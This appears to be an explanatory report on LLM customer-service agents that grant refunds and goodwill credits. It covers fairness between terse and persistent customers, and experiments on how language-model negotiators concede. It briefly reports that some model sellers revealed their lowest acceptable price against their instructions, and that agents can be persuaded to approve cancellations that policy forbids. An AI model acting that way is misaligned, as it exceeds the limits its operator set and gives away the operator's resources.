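# Negotiating with AI agents: who talks their way into refunds, discounts and exceptions

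## What is a discretionary benefit, and how does an AI agent grant one?

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT, to hold conversations and take actions through other software. In customer service, these actions include issuing refunds, sending discount codes, waiving fees and making exceptions to rules. The operator is the company or public body that deploys the agent and sets its instructions.

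Before language models, automated phone and chat menus took every customer through the same fixed branches. An LLM agent reads whatever the customer writes. AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm) contrasts its own agents with "rigid decision trees", saying that the model chooses each action based on what the customer seems to want and what the previous action returned. The customer's words therefore help decide the case, and two people with the same facts can receive different amounts. How much those amounts can differ depends on how much the agent is allowed to give.

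### What the operator owes and what the agent may add

Lee and Morgan are imaginary customers of the same online shop. Each bought a lamp for $80 and paid $6 for delivery by Friday. Both lamps came the following Wednesday, and the delay caused them the same trouble. Under the shop's policy, the shop refunds the delivery fee on any parcel more than two days late. The agent may also add a goodwill credit of up to $20 if the delay had "a significant impact" on the customer.

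Lee writes one line asking whether there is anything back for a parcel that came five days late, and accepts the first answer. Morgan sends three well-written paragraphs about the missed date and the spoiled weekend, explicitly asks for compensation, and follows up three times after the first answer. These follow-ups count as pressure rather than evidence because they restate the case without adding any new relevant facts.

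The $6 is an entitlement, which the operator owes a user under a rule once the facts are clear. The credit is a discretionary benefit, which the agent may grant but does not owe. If Morgan ends with $26 and Lee with $6, the entire $20 difference is discretionary. Persistence can also affect entitlements. An agent may wrongly refuse the $6, and a customer who objects may then get it, but that customer receives only what was already owed.

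Morgan's three returns can be described with terms from the study of bargaining. A concession is a move by the agent from its opening position towards what the user wants, say from no credit to $5 and then to $10. A party's reservation price is the worst price at which it would still accept a deal. Suppose a shop would sell a lamp for as little as *s* = $60 and a buyer would pay as much as *b* = $80. Both would accept any price in that interval, which is called the bargaining range. At a price *p* the seller gains *p* − *s* and the buyer gains *b* − *p*. The two gains always add up to *b* − *s*, here $20, so haggling inside the range only divides a fixed amount. If *s* is higher than *b*, there is no price both would accept, so there is no deal.

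Goodwill works in much the same way. The shop's limit is the $20 cap, and the customer's limit is the smallest credit they would accept to drop the matter. That is zero for Lee and may be $15 for Morgan, though the agent can only guess Morgan's figure from the conversation. The delivery fee has no such range, because the shop owes $6 regardless of what Lee would have accepted.

### What agents grant today

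Companies can already buy AI agents that issue refunds. AWS's *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025) describes a voice agent that greets a caller by name, looks up the order and processes a refund within one call. A year later, on 30 November 2026, AWS added a feature called Resolutions to the same product, now named Amazon Connect Customer. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now*, the agent handles a wrong delivery by verifying the order, confirming the error, generating a return address and issuing the refund. It passes the case to a person only if the sum exceeds the company's pre-approved refund limit or the case needs human judgment. The release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *Amazon Connect Updates & Release Notes*, extends the same method to disputes, insurance claims and loan applications, with staff handling approvals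 and exceptions. AWS is the vendor, and the business that buys the product is the operator, which sets the limit on how much the agent can refund without a person.

Nubank, a digital bank, has documented its own agents in more detail. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes the bank's Card Management agent, which handles more support chats than any other Nubank agent in Brazil. The agent deals with bank cards and their delivery, so it mostly grants services, such as a replacement card, and seldom money. Customers repeat requests there too, and Nubank gave an early version of the agent's predecessor a check against reissuing a card that had recently been reissued. In live trials, Nubank judged the agent by the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person and by satisfaction scores from a survey after the chat. Neither measure would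 show whether two customers with the same problem got the same treatment.

Elsewhere, a person still makes the decision and the software carries it out. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that L'Oréal's advisers used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes to issue a discount code, and now type a prompt. Advisers may grant discounts more readily now that issuing one takes so little effort.

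Anthropic and OpenAI, which both build language models, keep free text out of the early part of their own refund processes. According to Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan*, the customer picks a reason from a list and goes through an eligibility check before any refund. OpenAI shows the customer an automatic summary of refund eligibility in the chat window before connecting them with an agent. This kind of check doesn't need a language model, and writing well doesn't help a customer pass it.

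### One refund request, step by step

AWS's set-up guide for companies, *Use agentic self-service*, shows the parts an operator uses to build such an agent. Lee's and Morgan's requests would pass through them in the following order.

The user's message comes first, and Lee's and Morgan's already differ. Lee has not mentioned the spoiled weekend or asked for compensation, so the agent sees no impact and no claim for a credit. Morgan has described the impact and asked for a credit, and may have had an AI write the paragraphs. In a phone call, the agent can also use the customer's voice. AWS advertises agents that detect how customers speak and adapt their own tone to match.

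Along with the customer's message, the model receives a system prompt, a standing text in which the operator sets out the agent's role, manner and rules. The shop's two clauses would normally appear there. The prompt is the same for Lee and Morgan, but the model reads the policy and the complaint together, so a complaint that echoes a clause's wording is easier to match to it. Morgan, who wrote of "a significant impact on my weekend", has already stated part of what the agent has to decide.

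The agent then looks up the order with a tool call, a short structured request (such as a function name and an order number) that the model writes and ordinary software executes. The software returns the promised and actual dates. The customer's wording matters least at this step, because the database holds the same five-day delay for both customers. The agent can learn other facts only from the customer. In *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop, the airline's agent must get the reason for a cancellation and classify it as a change of plan, a cancellation by the airline, or something else. Some tickets can be cancelled only for certain reasons, so the passenger's choice of words can decide whether the ticket qualifies.

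Once it has the order data, the model decides which clauses apply, whether the impact was significant and, if so, what the credit should be. No formula links the facts to the sum, and experiments suggest that the model often commits to an offer early. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) built 2,500 complaint scenarios from real exchanges on the social network X, had a simulated customer disclose the story a little at a time, and recorded when each agent first offered goodwill. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, did so in its first reply in 92 per cent of conversations, when the customer had disclosed about 19 per cent of the relevant information. GPT-4o mini made its first offer that early in 63 per cent of conversations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, did so in 31 per cent, and waited until its second reply in another 48 per cent. If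 a customer stops after one exchange, as Lee does, the opening message may be the only evidence the agent considers.

If the customer accepts, the model makes a second tool call to send the money, giving the order number and an amount. For Lee, the amount would be $6. Morgan declines the offer and writes again three times, and each time the model repeats the judgment step with a longer conversation as input. The operator uses a permission profile to set which tools the agent may use. Any limit the software enforces applies when the model makes the payment call, but the payment system will execute any amount within that limit, whether $6 or $26.

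The customer's wording also affects the record left by the last step. In the AWS guide's example of a handover to human staff, the model fills in a form with what the customer wants, a summary of up to 500 characters, the customer's mood (positive, neutral or frustrated) and a reason for the handover, chosen from a list that includes "customer_frustration" and "policy_exception". Under the sample instructions, the agent hands over when the customer expresses frustration or asks for a person, so Morgan could reach a member of staff who may have wider powers, and Lee would not. The staff member would start from the model's short account of the case, including its label for Morgan's mood. An operator who later wants to know why one customer got $20 and another got nothing will find the reason only if the record has a field for it.

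### Where the discretion comes from

Part of an agent's discretion comes from words that the policy leaves undefined. The imaginary shop's rules don't define how much trouble makes an impact significant, and real examples are no more precise. Amazon (2024), promoting an earlier version of its product, described an airline that finds frequent flyers facing a "significant delay" and offers them lounge access or compensation that varies with their loyalty status and past travel. Amazon has since recognised a related problem in the forms managers use to score service conversations. In October 2026 it added an automatic check for questions worded too loosely for AI to score reliably. In the release note's example, the check would have the manager spell out "a sales disclosure" in a question about whether an agent gave one.

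Operators also create discretion on purpose by permitting goodwill gestures. The airline policy in *τ-bench* lets the agent offer a certificate worth $100 per person on the booking when the airline cancels a flight. The passenger must have silver or gold status, travel insurance or a business-class seat. For a delayed flight, the certificate is worth $50 per person, and the passenger must also want to change or cancel the booking. The policy forbids the agent to raise the subject unless the passenger complains and explicitly asks for compensation. The benchmark's successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), keeps the condition that the passenger must ask. An eligible family of four on a cancelled flight can therefore receive $400 or nothing, depending on whether one of them asks, even if the agent follows the policy perfectly.

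When the policy also leaves the amount open, the offer depends heavily on the model. In simulations by Ng and colleagues, Qwen3-32B offered on average 3.75 times as much goodwill in airline complaints as Llama 3.3 70B. Most models offered more for serious failures than for slight ones, but on the study's normalised scale Qwen3-32B gave more for low-severity complaints (0.25) than Gemini 2.5 Flash gave for high-severity ones (0.24). The agents worked without any company's full policy manual, so the results apply to cases where the operator leaves the sum to the model, and the gaps would be smaller at a shop with a fixed cap.

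An agent can also have discretion that the operator did not intend, because a rule exists only as a sentence in the prompt. Under the *τ-bench* airline policy, the booking software does not check whether a cancellation meets the rules, so the agent must. If the agent wrongly approves a cancellation, because it misread a rule or a passenger persuaded it, the cancellation goes through. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times each on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from *τ²-Bench*. One airline clause allows compensation for a delay "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". It is unclear whether a passenger who asks to change a booking but then keeps it qualifies. In two tasks, the benchmark's reference answer took the generous reading. The agents almost always took the strict one and withheld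 the compensation certificate, matching the reference in one run out of 24.

The models differed in how they handled other gaps in the policy. The policy bars changes to the cheapest tickets but doesn't cover cancelling such a ticket and booking a new one, which has the same effect. In one task that depended on this gap, GPT-5 matched the reference answer in none of its four runs, Kimi-K2-Thinking in two and Mistral-Large-3 in three. Results also varied 1.62 times as much from run to run on tasks with such gaps as on other tasks. A passenger's outcome could therefore depend on which model the airline uses, and could vary by chance even with the same model.

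Cao also found two unclear clauses in the retail policy, but neither affected any task. The retail software checks an order's status before each action and refuses a second attempt, so the outcome is the same however the clauses are read. Cao attributes the contrast with the airline to the combination of the airline's more complicated rules and more permissive software, though two domains are too few to separate these causes. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a set of tests with simulated customers who differ in manner and persistence, reports a similar result from piloting its customer-service cases with one model. The customer's behaviour changed the outcome only where the written policy offered a route to a different one, such as escalation to a manager after a refusal. *PersonaChatBench* kept the cases with such a route for that reason, so its scores describe situations that a customer can influence.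 Morgan's extra paragraphs and three returns can earn a credit because the second clause exists. They should not earn Morgan any more than Lee's one line did on the delivery fee, because the dates are in the database and the rule is in plain figures.

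## When is it unfair that one user gets more than another?

The usual starting point is the principle, from law and ethics, that like cases should be treated alike, but this doesn't settle which cases are alike. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, follow the legal scholar Peter Westen in holding that people are alike or unalike only with respect to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman who make widgets equally well are alike for the purpose of hiring factory workers, but not for choosing players for a men's basketball team.

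Whether Lee and Morgan are alike therefore depends on what the goodwill credit is for. If it is meant to make up for the trouble a late parcel caused, they are alike, and nothing justifies the $20 gap between them. If it is meant to keep customers who would otherwise leave, they may differ, because Morgan sounds ready to leave and Lee doesn't. The shop's written rule mentions only the impact of the delay, so a manager who defended the gap as a way to keep Morgan would be using a criterion the shop never adopted.

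Differences in what happened to customers can justify giving one more than another for almost any kind of benefit, since a parcel ten days late is a worse failure than one three days late. Need matters when the benefit exists to meet need, as with emergency housing money, but is hardly relevant to the price of a lamp. A firm that wants repeat custom can defend rewarding loyalty, especially if it publishes its terms so that customers know how to qualify.

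Effort, eloquence and stamina are harder to defend as reasons to give one user more, because they may accompany a good reason without being one. The spoiled weekend Morgan describes in three paragraphs is relevant, but the polish of the writing is not, and Morgan's three follow-ups only added pressure. Lee's weekend was spoiled too, and the agent would have learned this by asking Lee one question.

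On this view, a discretionary benefit is fair if the operator could openly state its reason for each difference in what users get, the reason fits the benefit's purpose, and every user had the same chance to supply the relevant facts. The test for entitlements is stricter, because everyone who qualifies must get the full amount, however they ask.

### Equal averages, unequal cases

An agent can fail these tests for groups or for individuals. A group disparity is an average difference in outcomes between groups of users whose cases are alike. Arbitrariness is a change in one user's outcome caused by wording, order or chance rather than the facts. In the invented example below, four customers had parcels that were equally late and caused them the same trouble. The agent receives each complaint in two wordings that state the same facts.

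| Customer | Age group | Credit with wording A | Credit with wording B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Under 40 | $20 | $0 |
| Ben | Under 40 | $0 | $20 |
| Carol | Over 60 | $20 | $0 |
| Dev | Over 60 | $0 | $20 |

Each age group averages $10 under either wording, so an auditor who compares averages finds no disparity, even though each customer's credit depends entirely on the wording. An agent could also ignore wording and still discriminate by age, for example by giving $15 to everyone under 40 and $5 to everyone over 60. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) measures the two problems separately in AI decisions on consumer complaints.

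### Does an arbitrary decision wrong anyone?

Most people can explain why it is wrong to pay one age group less than another, but it is less obvious why an arbitrary decision would be wrong. Creel and Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. Calling a decision arbitrary could mean that it was unpredictable, that no rule constrained it, or that it was unreasonable, and they find the last meaning the most plausible. For a private firm, they say, a reasonable decision is one that serves the firm's own aims. A rejected borrower who calls the decision arbitrary is then accusing the bank of choosing a poor way to make money, and the bank has no duty to the borrower to make money well.

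They take a different view when many firms use the same system. If one employer interviews only people with purple shoelaces, other candidates lose one chance at a job, but they lose a thousand if a thousand employers buy software with the same quirk. Excluding people from jobs or credit on that scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none, because it doesn't even serve the firms that use it. Rival products may also share a quirk if their makers trained them on the same data.

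Creel and Hellman propose breaking up this uniformity instead of trying to find each arbitrary feature. In one version, which they take from earlier computer science research, an employer keeps several models of about equal accuracy and picks one at random for each decision. An applicant whom one model wrongly rejects will then sometimes be evaluated by another.

Their argument applies only partly to refund agents. They accept that the concern is less serious when the good matters less, and a $20 credit matters little. If a few models come to serve most shops, banks and airlines, and all respond better to the same writing style, a terse customer like Lee would lose a little at each. Losing shop credits this way hardly amounts to exclusion, but losing hardship payments or repeatedly paying bank fees might.

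Creel and Hellman also assume a system that always gives the same answer to the same input, but Cao's airline tests showed that language models' answers vary from run to run. By Creel and Hellman's reasoning, this variation does less harm than consistently favoring one style, because different people lose out each time. Even so, a customer whom the shop owes $6 should get it on every run.

The exceptions Creel and Hellman allow may matter more in customer service than in hiring. If a firm announces its criteria, people may have a claim to be judged by them, either because the announcement is a promise or because people relied on it, though Creel and Hellman are unsure how often reliance is enough. A published refund policy looks much like a promise. Lee's claim under the goodwill clause is weaker if the clause appears only in the agent's instructions, which no customer has read.

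### The case for haggling

Morgan's defenders could reply that Morgan bargained better. Nobody has to haggle, and two people who agree on a price both prefer the deal to none. Haggling can also help buyers whom a fixed price would shut out. In the earlier lamp example, the shop would accept no less than $60 and the buyer would pay up to $80. Suppose a second customer would pay up to $65. At a fixed price of $80, the shop sells one lamp and gains $20. At $65 it sells two but gains only $10, so it charges $80 and the second customer goes without. If the shop can bargain each customer up to their limit, it sells both lamps and gains $25. The first customer pays no more than before, and the second gets a lamp.

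A car dealer with some market power can charge different customers different prices, which economists call price discrimination. Zettelmeyer, Scott Morton and Silva-Risso describe this as a common explanation for why dealers negotiate.

Complaining takes time, so a customer who keeps at it may also have suffered more than one who gives up. But the credit is worth the same $20 to everyone, and a customer who only wants the money will keep asking as long as the likely gain outweighs the trouble. Persistence therefore also reflects spare time, confidence and ease with words. Lee and Morgan suffered the same harm, so any difference in their persistence reflects only those other factors.

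The defence looks strongest for shop discounts. The shop owes nobody a discount, and a customer who dislikes the price can go elsewhere. New cars are a good test, because buyers in North America nearly always negotiate the price.

For *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (1995), Ayres and Siegelman sent 38 trained testers to bargain for 306 cars at 153 dealerships around Chicago. At each dealership, a white man and a second tester bargained separately for the same model. All the testers were aged 28 to 32, had similar education, wore similar clothes and followed a script that fixed how they made counteroffers. In their final offers, dealers asked black men for about $1,100 more on average than they asked white men for, and black women for about $410 more. They asked white women for $92 more, a gap small enough to be chance. In 43.5 per cent of pairs, the white man's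 opening quote was lower than the final offer the other tester got after an average of 45 minutes of bargaining.

The testers made the same effort and used much the same words, so bargaining skill probably doesn't explain the differences in price. Ayres and Siegelman suspect that dealers used race and gender to guess the most each buyer would pay, though their data didn't strongly support any single theory. The testers bought nothing, so the figures are quotes rather than sale prices.

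*Repairing the Damage* (Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer, 2013) later tested such guesswork more directly by having callers ask repair shops to price a new radiator for a 2003 Toyota Camry. When callers said they had no idea of the cost, shops quoted women more than men. When callers named a price they expected to pay, the gap disappeared. Callers quoted more than their target then asked the shop to match it. Of those requests, 26 per cent won some reduction, a chance that customers miss if they don't know they can ask. Women were 10 percentage points more likely than men to succeed.

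Prices in completed sales vary widely too. Chandra, Gulati and Sallee (2017), in *Who Loses When Prices Are Negotiated?*, analysed 9.5 million American new-car sales from 2002 to 2006 and compared buyers of the same model, year and trim in the same state. Even after adjustment for timing, financing and location, the dealer's margin was almost $1,200 higher at the 75th percentile than at the 25th, a gap about as large as the average margin. Women over 70 paid the most, about $236 more than men in their early thirties. Chandra and colleagues attribute at least a fifth of the variation to age and gender. Up to four-fifths may therefore be variation among buyers of the same age and gender, which a comparison of group averages would miss. Some of this may reflect shopping around, which buyers can at least learn to do.

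The car market also casts doubt on how voluntary haggling is. Women are about 60 per cent of Americans over 70 but made only 32 per cent of car purchases in that age group, and Chandra and colleagues suspect that some stay away because they do badly in negotiations. They cite a survey in which 59 per cent of car buyers said they hate haggling. When the researchers excluded sales with a trade-in, the premium that the oldest women paid fell to about $100 and the premium for the oldest men almost vanished, so simpler deals seem to make bargaining less unequal. Haggling over discounts is easiest to defend where customers know they can ask, can readily buy elsewhere, and deal with a seller who doesn't use who they are to guess the most they would pay.

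### Remedies after a firm's own failure

Unequal treatment is harder to justify when a parcel is late, because Lee and Morgan have already paid and only have to ask for something because the shop made a mistake. They can buy their next lamp from a rival, but no rival will compensate them for this one. Lee may be willing to accept nothing out of modesty, or because of not knowing that credits exist, but that doesn't make the delay any shorter. Morgan also loses time complaining about the shop's mistake. Even loyalty is a weak reason to give one customer more, at least for the part of the compensation that makes up the loss, because a new customer's parcel was just as late.

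Researchers who study complaints divide customers' sense of fairness into three parts. Distributive justice concerns whether the remedy matches the loss and compares well with what others received. Procedural justice concerns how the firm decided on the remedy, including how long it took, whether it heard the customer's side and whether it applied its rules consistently. Interactional justice concerns whether the firm treated the customer courteously and honestly and gave an explanation.

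An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. Lee gets a quick, polite reply and $6, and may leave satisfied. Lee can't see that Morgan got $26, and doesn't know that mentioning the weekend could have led to a credit.

Customer satisfaction is a poor guide to whether remedies are fair. In *Rationing Services*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky observes that clients of public agencies sometimes approve of a service, whatever its quality, because staff treated them with respect. He writes that some judges give thoughtful attention to people with weak cases before ruling against them, and that those people report being grateful. An operator can make its agent courteous to everyone at almost no cost.

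### Public aid and front-line officials

Bargaining over public aid would often be unfair because the applicants in greatest need are the least able to refuse an offer. An agency that settled each claim at the lowest sum the applicant would accept would tend to pay the neediest least, and most applicants have no other agency to turn to.

Officials nevertheless have a good deal of discretion. In *Street-level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky uses the term "street-level bureaucrats" for teachers, police officers, social workers and others who deal directly with the public. He writes that they are supposed to respond to individuals but have to process people in bulk. They cope by rationing, and much of the rationing depends on how much effort clients can make. Lipsky notes that an agency that takes complaints only in writing may deter frivolous ones, but it also deters people who would have complained if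 it were easier.

Officials also ration by controlling information, for example by telling favoured clients how to work the system. Lipsky cites a survey in which just over 1 per cent of Detroit residents said they needed a lawyer for a family matter, although about 40 per cent of clients at legal aid and neighbourhood law offices had first come for help with one. The figures describe different populations, so they don't measure unmet need, but they fit Lipsky's argument that people often recognise a need only when somebody offers to meet it. The airline policy in *τ-bench* lets the agent offer compensation only to passengers who ask, which similarly favours those who already know they can.

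Discretion can also help people who ask badly or not at all. *Walking the Talk of Social Equity?* draws on interviews with social service providers in Israel about informal help they gave clients from their own resources. Some helped clients they thought deserving, and some also helped clients typically considered undeserving, to reduce inequality. A rule that removed all discretion would stop both kinds of help.

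Discretion is hard to supervise. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, point out that decisions become harder to audit against one standard as officials tailor them more closely to individual cases, a trade-off that economists have also modelled formally. They argue that AI moves discretion between levels of an organisation rather than simply reducing it. With an LLM agent, some discretion passes to the people who write the instructions and train the model, who never meet the applicant. If the agent favours fluent applicants, it affects everyone who applies, not just one official's caseload.

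### Who pays for the concessions

Chandra and colleagues conclude that some car buyers subsidise others. The subsidy may come from only a few buyers, because Ayres and Siegelman note that some dealerships may earn up to half their profits from a tenth of their sales. Such a dealership has little reason to post a fixed price, because it would lose the high margins on those sales.

Goodwill credits can have the same effect. Suppose the lamp shop delivers 400 parcels late in a month, causes each customer the same trouble, and pays $20 each to the 100 who persist. That costs $2,000. If the shop recovers the money by adding $1 to each of its next 2,000 orders, the quiet customers who buy again help pay for credits they never received. For the same $2,000, it could have sent all 400 customers $5 each without waiting for anyone to complain.

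If the shop's owners absorb the cost instead, Morgan's credit takes no money from Lee. A public fund with a fixed budget has no owners to absorb it, so each extra payment to a persistent applicant leaves less for the others, including those who gave up after the first refusal.

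## How do language models bargain, and what makes them concede?

Most experiments on what makes language models concede have them haggle over a price, because researchers can then measure each concession in money. A model usually plays the customer as well. The lamp shop's agent most resembles the seller in these experiments, since it holds the money and its instructions limit what it can give.

### One negotiation with numbers

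Suppose an owner lists a house for $240,000 but would accept $225,000, and a buyer would pay up to $235,000. Neither knows the other's limit. As in the lamp example, a deal creates a fixed total gain, or surplus, of $10,000. A price of $230,000 splits it equally.

The seller opens at $240,000 and the buyer at $220,000. The seller comes down to $235,000 and the buyer goes up to $225,000. After some smaller moves they agree on $230,000, so each has conceded $10,000. When both sides concede equally, the price lands halfway between the opening offers. If the buyer had opened at $216,000, equal concessions would have led to $228,000, saving the buyer $2,000 without any need to argue for it. The buyer could also have reached $228,000 after opening at $220,000 if the seller had conceded $12,000 and the buyer only $8,000.

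Pushing for a better price can also end the talks. If a buyer will pay at most *b* and reaches a deal in a share *q* of talks at an average price *p*, the average gain per talk is *q*(*b* − *p*). With a limit of $235,000, a buyer who pays an average of $230,000 and closes nine talks in ten gains $4,500 per talk, while one who pays $228,000 but closes only six in ten gains $4,200.

### How much model sellers give away

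*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used a house sale with the same limits. The researchers took human results from an earlier experiment and had four small OpenAI models each play both sides in 100 conversations. People typically split the surplus equally, while the model sellers gave the buyer most or all of it.

| Negotiators | Median price | Seller's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
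| People | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | 0% |

Seller agents running on GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. A refund agent that behaved the same way would tell customers the largest credit it could give.

Shah and colleagues also report that human buyers opened at about $230,500, near the middle of the range, while all four models, as buyers, opened at $225,000, the seller's floor. These figures are probably not literal opening offers, because they come from a curve fitted to all of a negotiator's offers. The matching figure for human sellers is $229,500, which is below the human buyers' figure, and a seller who opened below the buyer's offer would have had a deal at once. The model buyers may also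 have only been following instructions, since the buyer prompts printed in the study, which belong to a later set of tests, name $225,000 as the target price. That would still not explain why the sellers gave way.

The fitted curve has the form *y* = *m* + *h* tanh(*kx* − *c*), where *x* is the turn and *y* the offer. The tanh function traces an S shape between −1 and 1, so the offers move across a span of 2*h* centred on *m*. The value of *k* sets how suddenly they move, and *c* sets when. Shah and colleagues derive two measures from it:

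- **Burstiness** multiplies *k* by *h*, after rescaling each to lie between 0 and 1. It is high when a negotiator makes large concessions quickly.
- **The concession-rigidity index** is 1 − 1.32/(|*k*|*T*), where *T* is the number of turns. The steep middle of the curve lasts 1.32/|*k*| turns and contains about 58 per cent of the full movement. The index is therefore close to 1 for someone who holds firm, moves in one short burst and holds firm again, and close to 0 for someone who gives a little on every turn.

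Human buyers scored 0.64 on the rigidity index in talks that averaged 5.6 turns, so they made most of their concessions within about two turns. The GPT-4.1-mini buyer scored 0.008, so it spread its concessions over the whole talk. Its offers centred on $225,000, the best price it could get, and it typically paid that amount, although Shah and colleagues suggest that it was too compliant. The index measures when a negotiator concedes, not how much, so one with almost no rigidity may still concede very little.

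In human bargaining, a buyer with other houses to choose from can hold out for a lower price than one who needs a home now. Shah and colleagues wrote both situations into the prompts and found that they had little effect on the prices the models agreed to. Given a description of the house and recent local prices, GPT-4o mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six scenarios, whichever side was in the stronger position. GPT-4.1-nano settled at or near $235,000 in all six.

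Larger models also give things away, even when they know what the other side wants. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) had the open model Qwen3-235B negotiate car sales with ten terms, including price, colour and warranty, and repeated the tests with DeepSeek-R1. Each side had its own private weighting of the terms. In some talks, the researchers gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities. A shrewd seller who learns that the buyer badly wants a certain interior would grant it and ask for a higher price.

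The Qwen sellers often let buyers have their preferred options without asking for much in return. When the two sides preferred different vehicle models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Average prices differed by less than $1,000 depending on whether the seller or the buyer gave way on the vehicle model or the interior. The models' reasoning about the other side was fairly accurate. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70 per cent of what informed buyers wrote in their reasoning about the seller's main priorities was correct.

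Cosentino and colleagues scored each side's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal contract). Telling the seller about the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's average from 0.65 to 0.72. The seller's average fell from 0.45 to 0.40, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and the share of talks that failed rose from 13 to 22 per cent. These averages appear to cover only talks that ended in a deal. If every failed talk counts as zero, the extra information helped neither side, since the buyer's average hardly changes, at about 0.56, and the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31.

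The final price was much more strongly correlated with the first price anyone named than with how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues didn't set the opening prices, so they can't show that those prices caused the difference. If refund agents behave similarly, a customer who starts by asking for $20 would do better than one who, like Lee, asks whether they can get anything back. When both agents had to write down what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer, failed talks among informed pairs rose from 13 to 20 per cent, and their deals were no more efficient.

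### Newer models

Recent models nearly always reach a deal, but they divide the surplus differently. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract with nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. The agents agreed 98.9 per cent of the time. When a model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 with Google's and 70 with Alibaba's Qwen models.

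The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of talks, and the strongest never did. However, more capable models did not always get a larger share of the surplus. Qwen's flagship model kept only 27 per cent when selling to other companies' best models. Liang and Xu say this qualifies the result of Project Deal, an Anthropic trial in which stronger agents got better terms for the employees they represented.

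The largest influence on the split was a line in the prompt that set how patient each side should be. It accounted for 90 per cent of the variation that the experiment's design could explain. Before a conversation starts, an operator can therefore change how much is available to customers through its choice of model and instructions.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tests the newest models in these experiments, but it was published in August, before that autumn's models were released. In it, 18 models run a simulated business for a year and buy stock from suppliers. A buyer who accepted every supplier's first quote would keep 50 per cent of the bargaining range. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the most, at 81 per cent, and Kimi K2.6 kept the least, at 60 per cent. Only 73 of the 12,060 completed talks with honest suppliers ended without a deal.

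The suppliers followed six patterns of behaviour, and average results varied only a quarter as much between these patterns as between models. This suggests that the choice of model matters more than how the other side behaves, at least when the model is buying. Liang and Xu's Qwen results show that a model that bargains hard as a buyer may still be a generous seller.

### Warmth and dominance

Customers who can't choose the shop's model can still choose their tone. The largest test of tone is an MIT-led competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every entrant's agent negotiated with every other's, which produced about 120,000 negotiations in the first version of the study and over 180,000 in the version published in 2026. In the first version, all the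 agents ran on GPT-4o mini, so they differed mainly in their instructions.

The agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The chair negotiation was only about price. The other two covered several terms, so both sides could gain by conceding the terms that mattered less to them.

To measure tone, Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, score each entrant's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and sympathetic) and for dominance (being assertive and competitive). One of the researchers independently rated some of the prompts as a check. The scores measure what entrants asked their agents to do, not how the agents behaved, although agents with warmer instructions did express more gratitude in the talks.

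In the chair sale, warmth helped agents reach a deal but didn't clearly change the price. The study's fitted equation implies that an agent with no warmth would reach a deal in about 55 per cent of its talks, and one with the maximum warmth score in about 73 per cent. Neither warmth nor dominance had a statistically significant effect on how much value an agent claimed, whether or not the calculation included failed talks. Together the two scores explained 0.2 per cent of the variation in value claimed.

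According to the study's summary, dominant agents claimed more once they had a deal and warm agents claimed less, but this holds only for the talks with several terms, where the effects were small. Among completed deals, going from the lowest to the highest warmth score lowered an agent's result by about 61 points out of roughly 1,800, and the same change in dominance raised it by about 41. With failed talks included, the warmest agents came out about 260 points ahead because they closed more deals. A request for a shop discount is more like the chair sale, where dominance had no clear benefit.

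One entry, "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to lie, threaten and attack. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, so it had trouble claiming value. Another entry, "Therapist 2.0", scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its instructions were to build rapport and then use what it learned to get all the value it could, and it did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

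Cold agents did badly partly because their opponents could leave. Vaccaro and colleagues told every agent that it could walk away, but a refund agent normally has to keep answering the customer. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, thinks warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it stays despite rude treatment, as Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. A customer who is rude to a refund agent therefore probably risks less than a rude agent did in the competition.

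### Anger and the talks that fail

Two studies of anger seem to disagree. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 bargain in every buyer-seller combination over 20 items from classified ads. It gave some buyers one emotion to express throughout and gave the sellers none. Angry or disgusted buyers often saved more than buyers with no assigned emotion.

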